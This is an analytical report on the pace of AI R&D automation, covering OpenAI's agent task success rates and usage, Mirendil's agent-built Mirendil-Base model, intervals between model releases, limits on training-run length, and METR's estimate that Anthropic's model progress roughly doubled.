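The September success rates also included tasks on which a researcher had steered the agent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The 46% figure includes only unaided successes, so it isn't directly comparable with the September rates.

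### What a 46% success rate is worth

On tasks of four to eight hours, the unaided success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Together with the rates for shorter tasks, this allows a rough estimate of the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's own work. If typical tasks take three hours in the shorter group and six in the longer one, the curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and about 2.4 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months.

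In METR's latest tests, the best models have a time horizon of about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The OpenAI estimate uses two data points per month, and its March figure lies outside the range of the data, so its doubling time could easily be off by a month or two. These limitations can't explain the large difference between the OpenAI and METR horizons. Naam compared the horizons at 80% reliability and found that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

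Success rates differed widely between kinds of work. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. A failing training run often shows clear signs, such as a crash or a sudden rise in the model's errors. Inference code has to be fast and correct, and fit into a large existing system. Agents do very well at speeding up a single small program with an automatic score, so the difficulty probably lies in the other parts of writing inference code.

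A simple calculation shows what these rates could mean for a researcher's time. Suppose that a task would take t hours by hand. The researcher spends c hours instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the researcher's expected time is

T = c + (1 − p) × t

With a three-hour task and half an hour for instructions and checking, the results are:

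| Success rate | Researcher's expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% (two to four hours, October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 25% (inference code) | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

Delegation saves time only if p is greater than c / t, which is 17% in this example. The agents' success rate was barely above that level in March, so doubling it increased the saving from about 0.2 hours to 0.9. The calculation may understate the saving because it counts failed attempts as worthless, when they may leave useful code or be rescued by a short correction. It also assumes that half an hour of checking catches every mistake, which may overstate the saving.

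A perfect monitoring agent would free the people who watch a training run and, by catching problems early, reduce the computing time that OpenAI loses to failures. But it would do little to shorten a healthy run.

### When researchers change what they delegate

The main weakness of these figures is that researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as they learn what the agents are good at. They also write better instructions over time. The Rundown AI notes that the rise in success could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

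A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate. For example, if researchers delegated only the monitoring of training runs, with a success rate of 79%, and inference code, with a rate of 25%, the overall rate would be 30% when monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks. It would rise to 52% if monitoring grew to half, even with the agents no better at either job. OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift, because monitoring runs was one of the uses of agents that had grown noticeably since January.

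But a shift between kinds of work probably can't explain the whole rise. If inference code was the agents' worst kind of work in October, any mix of tasks at October's success rates would give at least 25%, and the actual rate in March was 23%. The March mix must have included easier work too, so the agents probably got better at some of the same kinds of task. This argument assumes that the rates for each kind of work apply to tasks of two to four hours. Researchers may also have started to pick easier tasks within each kind.

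Changes in which tasks people delegate can also hide progress. As people come to trust agents, they hand over messier problems that they would once have kept, and more of those attempts fail. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes part of this problem, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

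The 46% also excludes tasks that researchers keep for themselves. If they delegated half of their tasks of this length, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks unaided. If they delegated only the easiest tenth, agents would complete under 5%.

One remedy is to test each model on the same tasks, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI could save a set of tasks from March, including some that researchers chose not to delegate, and give them to each new model.

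Another approach is to start from a list of all the work that AI research involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates every task, including those that nobody delegates, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. OpenAI used Epoch's categories to classify what its agents did, but the success rate it reports covers only delegated work.

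Anthropic has published an index that weights its research and development tasks by the human working time they take. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, so it allows more human help than OpenAI's measure of unaided success. Claude also helped produce the ratings. For these reasons, comparing the 26% with OpenAI's 46% is not a reliable way to determine which company has automated more of its research.

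### Many more agents, but not many more experiments

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did at the start of the year. The median researcher used more than $600 of it a day by mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not on the company's own costs. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

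A fourfold rise in about two months is a doubling about every month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found the same recent trend in OpenAI's data. Use by the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

Agents' running time grew more slowly than spending. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and in October they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Spending may have grown faster because researchers switched to more expensive models or because their agents processed more text per hour. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that an earlier jump in spending, in late July, came from staff getting access to GPT-6 Astra before its release.

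Agent runtime is a poor measure of labour, since eight hours spent on a useless approach counts as a full workday. Other signs show more directly that agents save people time. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Researchers who get an answer from an agent don't have to wait for a colleague, and such waits are one reason development cycles are slow.

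Outputs rose less than AI use. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) reads the November charts as showing a roughly tenfold increase in agent use since July and about 8 times as many lines of code per contributor, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The rise in code is about the same as Anthropic's and just as likely to overstate the gain in useful work.

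In September, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. It also said that its supply of computing power had grown significantly over that time, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Amdahl's law would predict the later levelling-off if researchers can now write experiments faster than the chips can run them. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

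Grendel1209 argues that the flat number of experiments is evidence against METR's finding that AI has substantially sped up progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's models aren't far behind, so a large effect at one company should be visible at the other. This is a reasonable challenge, but the speed of research also depends on which experiments are run. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts with less than half the chip time because it chose better experiments. If AI also improved the choice of experiments at OpenAI, research there would speed up even if the number of experiments stayed flat.

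The November report also covers OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Of the outputs in the report, this index comes closest to measuring the rate of capability progress, because it tracks the models themselves. But a faster rise in the index would not show how much of the gain came from agents, since more computing power also produces better models.

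### What the researchers think of their agents

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they value agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the smaller team with agents would get as much done as the full team without them, each remaining person would do the work of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, people. This is well below the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported for themselves, perhaps because people think harder about value when they have to give something up for it. But the trade was hypothetical, and people are often wrong about how much AI helps them.

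In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", or careless, low-quality work, that the agents produce. Bad code can waste more time than it saves if a colleague has to find the fault later, and a faulty analysis can send a project in the wrong direction. Bad code would still increase the number of lines written, and either problem might increase the number of experiments.

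Measured by token use, the agents' role looks similar. In January they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August every category of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of what they wrote. That share may understate their influence, because a good suggestion about what to try next can fit in a paragraph, while the code to test it may take thousands of lines.

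The agents' role in choosing ideas seems to be growing. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. These are recollections of a few ideas, so they can't show what share of either model's improvement came from AI.

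### The research intern and the automated researcher

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it now says it has met that goal. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

This definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. In October, a month after OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, agents still failed to finish 65% of delegated tasks of four to eight hours on their own. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition requires only that the system can do such tasks, and an intern may ask for help. But "intern" then describes work that agents can sometimes do, and a manager who gave them a three-day project would need to check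 on it along the way.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Unlike the intern, which works on tasks that people define, the automated researcher would set its own research questions, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. This is a much larger step than going from two-hour tasks to two-day tasks, because OpenAI's staff still find AI's research judgement lacking.

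According to the September report, people at OpenAI still make those judgements and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also says in the report that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. On the same day, its chief scientist argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). OpenAI had already paused some of its training over the summer after a security incident.

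OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it doesn't expect overall progress to increase as quickly as its figures for agent use, code and experiments. It warns that a failure at any stage of development can hold up the whole process, and that the work agents are worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

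## How long a whole model takes to build

Companies seldom publish how long a whole model takes to build. In the clearest recent example, the San Francisco startup Mirendil built a large coding model in three and a half months, with its agents writing almost all the code.

### Mirendil-Base

Mirendil announced the model, Mirendil-Base, on 21 October 2026 in the article *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*. Mirendil said that one researcher working with agents had pretrained it for less than $10 million in computing costs, and repeated this when it announced new funding in November (Mirendil, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the $10 million covers the agents' use of AI, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run.

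The researcher chose which ideas to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and worked out why some of them failed. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the project's rules. The researcher and the agents could not use an existing pretraining framework or codebase, so they built the training infrastructure, the model's design and the data pipeline themselves, on top of general libraries such as PyTorch. They used only public data, and did not buy data, generate it with AI or train the model on another model's answers. The three and a half months therefore include work that most small teams would avoid by reusing what others have built.

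Mirendil gives the model's size only as a range, between 100 and 500 billion weights. To compare it with other large models, the company measured how well each one predicted the code in seven outside repositories published after Mirendil-Base's training. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives the scores in bits per byte, where lower is better:

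| Model | Bits per byte | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Has had further training |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | Pretrained only |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Has had further training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | Pretrained only |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | Pretrained only |

Training a model to be a useful assistant usually makes it a little worse at this kind of prediction, so Kimi K3's lead is probably larger than it looks, and Mirendil-Base's lead over GLM-5.3 is probably smaller. DeepSeek and Nemotron are fairer comparisons, and Mirendil-Base's score is 9% to 10% lower than theirs. But Mirendil-Base specialises in code, which should give it an advantage on a code-only test.

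The test also doesn't show whether the model can write working software. Mirendil ran the test itself, and no outside group appears to have published a test of the model.

Mirendil-Base isn't a frontier model, but Mirendil expects to reach that level with Mirendil-Base-XL, a much larger version that was 19% of the way through training in October. Mirendil-Base was the company's first model, so the agents that built it must have run on other developers' models. Mirendil says it hasn't reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, but it hopes to use its own models to help build the next one.

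Only one researcher worked on the model. 字母榜 says a model of this size usually takes a team of several dozen people or more, and hundreds at large companies. Using one researcher saved labour, but Mirendil hasn't said how long a full team would have taken, so its announcement doesn't show whether the agents also shortened the calendar time, or by how much.

The researcher also had a lot of support. Mirendil's staff of about 20 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and one of its founders built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research. The founders left Anthropic to start the company in December 2025, about ten months before the announcement. Some of that time presumably went into tools that the agents later used, such as Lor, the company's platform for running hundreds of agents at once. A second project by someone outside the company would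 better test how much one person can do in three and a half months.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own development

OpenAI had made a bolder claim about a more capable model in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* calls that model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". APH Networks' *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself*, a repost of a PC Mag article, and Headless Mode's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a blog post, add some detail to OpenAI's description. Between them, they list these jobs for early versions of the model:

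- debugging its own training
- diagnosing the results of tests
- analysing the quality of its interactions and proposing fixes
- improving the harness it runs in
- finding errors in how the software assembled its prompts, and reasons why the system too rarely reused earlier computations
- managing its own deployment, including adding and removing chips as demand changed

Only the first three or so jobs have much to do with making a better model. The others make a finished model run well for customers. None involves choosing the model's design or training data, setting its goals or deciding when to release it. According to PC Mag, GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't the primary tool in its own development.

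The model may have shortened its later training and testing, but it can hardly have shortened the long pretraining run, because even an early version can't debug code until most of that run is done.

OpenAI writes that its team was "blown away" by how much Codex sped up its own development, but gives no figure for the time saved. In the announcement, OpenAI also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as 25% faster, but that refers to how quickly the finished model works for users.

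The process was somewhat recursive because a partly trained model helped finish its own training. But people decided which of its suggestions to accept, and OpenAI hasn't shown that the next model went through the process any faster.

### The time between releases

GPT-5.3-Codex came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2. For comparison, the table lists the main releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google since 2023, with the dates the companies announced them.

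| Company | Model | Date | Months since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 14 March 2023 | |
| | Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 3.9 |
| | Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 7.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 3.5 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 8.2 |
| | Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 2.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.1 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |
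| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 4.1 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 7.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 6.2 |
| | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 4.0 |
| | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 7.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.7 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 1.8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | about 3 September 2026 | about 7 |
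| | GPT-6.2 Astra | by 26 November 2026 | under 3 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 10 May 2023 | |
| | Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | 6.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 2.3 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 9.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 3.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 7.8 |
| | Gemini 4 | by 6 November 2026 | under 12 |

Three of the dates are approximate. For GPT-6 Astra, the table uses the day its benchmark results appeared in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by the time Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. A version of Gemini 4 was out by the time of Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of how well models read scientific images.

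The gaps between releases have not shrunk much. The Anthropic models in the table came out an average of 5.1 months apart up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 4.8 months apart since then.

This result depends heavily on which models count as main releases. Fable 5.2 came five months after Fable 5, but Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in between. If those count, Anthropic released a new Claude model every five to six weeks.

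Counting only models with a new whole number leaves less room to choose which releases to compare. Anthropic took 12.6 months to go from Claude 4 to Fable 5, OpenAI took about 13 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and Google took at most 12 from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4. OpenAI's gap was much shorter than the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Google's earlier generations were also 11 to 12 months apart, while Anthropic took only 4 months for Claude 2 and 8 for Claude 3. Companies choose these numbers partly for marketing, so a whole number doesn't always mark a bigger advance than a decimal. Still, none of these gaps is close to hours, and they show no common trend towards getting shorter.

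Since work on successive models overlaps, the gaps also depend on how many models a company develops at once. A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the relationship for a company that starts and finishes models at a steady rate:

average development time = average gap between releases × average number of models in development

A company that releases a model every five months and always has three in development takes 15 months to build each one. If it starts working on six at a time, the gap between releases could fall to two and a half months, even though each model still takes 15 months. Outsiders rarely know how many models a company has in development.

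Mirendil is an exception, because it described its models in progress. In October it was giving Mirendil-Base further training, while a larger version was about 80% through pretraining and the XL version was 19% through. If the larger version comes out in December, it will follow Mirendil-Base by about two months, though its training began well before Mirendil-Base was announced. On 6 November, Artificial Analysis tested four released OpenAI models side by side, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so a new version number doesn't mean that OpenAI has updated its whole range.

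A new release may also be an old model with more training. By 12 November, Mirendil had introduced Fern, a coding and research model made by training Mirendil-Base further. The two models' dates are about three weeks apart, but the pretraining they share took three and a half months. Frontier companies rarely say which of their releases share a base, so the short gaps in the table could include many cases like this.

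Finally, companies choose when to release a model, which can be long after it finishes training. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company announced it. Competition may also affect the release date. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.3-Codex* noted, and it's unlikely that both happened to become ready that day. If companies hold models back for longer, perhaps for safety testing, the first gap grows even when development speeds up.

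### How long the final training run lasts

A model that doesn't reuse an old base takes at least as long to develop as it does to pretrain. Frontier companies no longer publish how long pretraining takes, so the best detailed figures come from open models of 2024. DeepSeek-V3's technical report gives 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or 54 days. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or at least 78 days. Mirendil-Base's experiments, data work and final run all had to fit into three and a half months, so the final run must have taken less than that.

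The Llama run used almost 12 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's but lasted less than 1.5 times as long, because Meta had eight times as many chips. Developers with more chips tend to use them to train larger models rather than to finish sooner.

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a hobby project that pretrained a model with 3.8 billion weights in 43 hours on eight rented chips. That model is tiny by current standards. But Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the AI startup matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about $0.5 million of computing, and used about $4 million to train a model that predicts text better than any available open base model.

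At the $2.90 per chip-hour that Vergnes paid, $4 million buys about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 14 hours on 100,000 chips. This is a rough estimate, because Magic used a different system and a training run never divides perfectly among so many chips. But it suggests that a company with a very large cluster could already do the final pretraining of a respectable model in about a day. This is the best case for building a whole model in hours, and it covers only that stage. Magic also spent an unstated amount of time improving its training method to get the cost this low, and it doesn't have 100,000 chips.

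Mirendil's budget of under $10 million does not by itself show what agents contribute. Magic credits its low costs to more efficient algorithms, and Mirendil also reports large savings from a better model design, data mix and low-level code.

A developer that wanted to finish a much larger run in hours would face several limits:

- **Chips and power.** Recent AI chips draw about a kilowatt each, so 100,000 of them need around 100 megawatts, plus more for cooling and networking. Ten times as many would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Agents that write code faster don't make power stations or chip factories appear sooner.
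- **Sequential steps.** Training updates the weights in steps, and each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. A run of 100,000 steps could finish in 14 hours only if each step took half a second. Developers can process more text in each step and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain point the extra text adds little.
- **Failures.** Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, about one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. Other problems come from the training itself. Marin, an open project that documents how it trains its models, had to change a 32-billion-weight model partway through because its error became unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000.

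Agents can help most with failures, since they already monitor training runs well at OpenAI. Better training methods can reduce the other limits. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a method in which the model reads groups of neighbouring tokens together during the first 20% to 40% of training. On models with 10 billion weights, this reached the same quality in a third to half of the time. If it worked equally well on a run as long as Llama's, training would take 26 to 39 days instead of 78. The developer could then release the same model sooner or use the full 78 days to train a better one.

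## METR's assessment of Anthropic: progress about twice as fast

In the autumn of 2026, METR scored Anthropic's models to measure how much each improved on the last, which release dates don't show. It was the fullest outside study so far of how fast a frontier company is progressing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

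AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This refers to how fast the systems' capabilities were improving, not how long Anthropic takes to build a model.

### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

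*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage by METR saying that Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to take Anthropic's benchmark scores for them as given.

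METR dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Judged by release dates alone, a company that started holding its models back for longer would seem to be slowing down.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even the unredacted report might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it all together.

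Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to give that judgement some weight.

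### How an index measures progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by placing many overlapping benchmarks on one scale. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which includes scores for the company's unreleased models.

The method comes from item response theory, which was developed for human exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built in this way:

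P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program adjusts θ, b and a until the predicted chances match the models' real results as closely as possible. ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks. It can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

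If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when its ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Going from 88% to 95% therefore takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 73%. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

To look for an acceleration, researchers plot the models' scores against their dates and ask whether the line becomes steeper. A simple version is:

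score before the break = c + m × t

score after the break = c + m × t + J + (r − 1) × m × (t − T)

Here t is the date, m is the earlier rate in points per year, and T is the date of the break. J is a one-off jump at T, and r is how many times faster scores rise afterwards. If r is 1 and J is positive, models got better all at once and then kept improving at the old rate. If J is zero and r is 2, each year after the break brings twice the earlier gain, with no sudden jump.

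These cases are easy to tell apart after several years, but a jump can look a lot like a steeper line when there is only one year of data from a handful of models, all with uncertain scores.

### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
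| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

On the main estimate, Anthropic's models gained in one year what used to take almost two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph, gives the new trend as 29 AECI points a year, so the old trend must have been about 15.

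The 95% interval understates the estimate's uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include.

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. This assumption matters so much because ability has no natural unit. Nobody can check directly whether going from 130 to 140 on an index is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points in one year and 29 in the next, but each point in the upper range represents only half as much improvement. The second year's gain is then equal to 14.5 of the old points, so progress did not accelerate. If points in the upper range represent more improvement, the acceleration is larger than it looks.

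METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark results can't show that progress has doubled. They do suggest some acceleration, because even the lowest estimate is above 1.

The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the main result. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would have made the later rise look too steep, and in that case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case adding those developers' models distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic. The published evidence doesn't favour either explanation. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger.

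Most of METR's team still settled on about 2. They based this partly on the redacted evidence, so readers can see why the answer might be 1.1 or 2.9, but not what persuaded METR that it was close to 2.

METR also limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", such as fixing a bug that a test can detect or solving a problem with a known answer. AI companies can train models on such tasks with automatic grading, and most benchmarks consist of them. The conclusion leaves out work in which people have to decide what a good result would be, such as designing evaluations. In November, METR's staff found none of the models' attempts at designing evaluations useful. The pace of progress on open-ended work may also have doubled, but an index made of gradable tasks wouldn't show it. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update that capabilities relevant to AI research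 are becoming harder to measure.

### Was Mythos Preview a one-off jump?

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, though he was always sceptical of this view. A single discovery could cause such a jump by making every later model better, but the company would need further discoveries to keep improving at the faster rate.

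Anthropic said at the time that people had made the discovery. In Mythos Preview's system card, it called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people involved, who did the work when only an earlier, weaker generation of models was available. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

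In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered three other possible explanations for the jump: a fluke, Anthropic catching up on ECI after lagging behind, and an unusually large increase in training compute.

Mythos Preview falls in the middle of the period METR measured. If Anthropic's account is correct, AI contributed little to one of the largest gains in that period, so AI can't account for all of the increase to 1.9 times.

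The unreleased models are the main evidence that progress didn't return to its old rate after the jump, and METR thought they made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz reports that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an Anthropic system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit the graph, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. That is plausible from the size of the numbers. If a one-off jump accounted for 5 of the 29 points in a year, the remaining 24 would be about 1.6 times the old rate.

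The unreleased models may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same pretrained models. If so, their scores largely repeat information the public models already provided. A few more releases would help more than further analysis of the same graph, because a one-off jump would make up a shrinking share of the total gain.

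### Has the whole field sped up?

Progress in AI has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score among all developers began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster that October. Agents at the time were too weak to do much AI research, so the likelier cause was reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

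Epoch AI tested this more thoroughly in April 2026. Using four measures of capability, it fitted the earlier data with eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It then judged each curve by how well it predicted the capability of later models, mainly over the next six months. This guards against choosing a complicated curve that matches the past by accident. Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases weren't making progress look faster than it was.

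On ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions companies now train them for. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration. But the result fits the suspicion that progress has sped up most where answers are easy to check, since the three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics.

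*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) uses this history to question METR's result. It points out that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, whose models overtook the others and so set the trend for the frontier. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's acceleration, it might also explain Anthropic's a year later.

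This is a serious alternative, partly because it requires no new cause. It would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when the estimate included other developers, since some of them had already sped up during METR's baseline period.

The timing is a difficulty for the reinforcement learning explanation, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. Anthropic may have needed those months to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, but only its internal records could confirm that. METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each kind of training, and still concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026. Because of the redactions, nostalgebraist couldn't see whether those data answered the objection.

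A change of leader can also make a whole field appear to speed up when no company has. Todd uses revenue as an example. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. The total sped up mainly because the faster-growing company became a larger part of it. Similarly, the top score on an index starts rising faster when a fast-improving company overtakes the leader.

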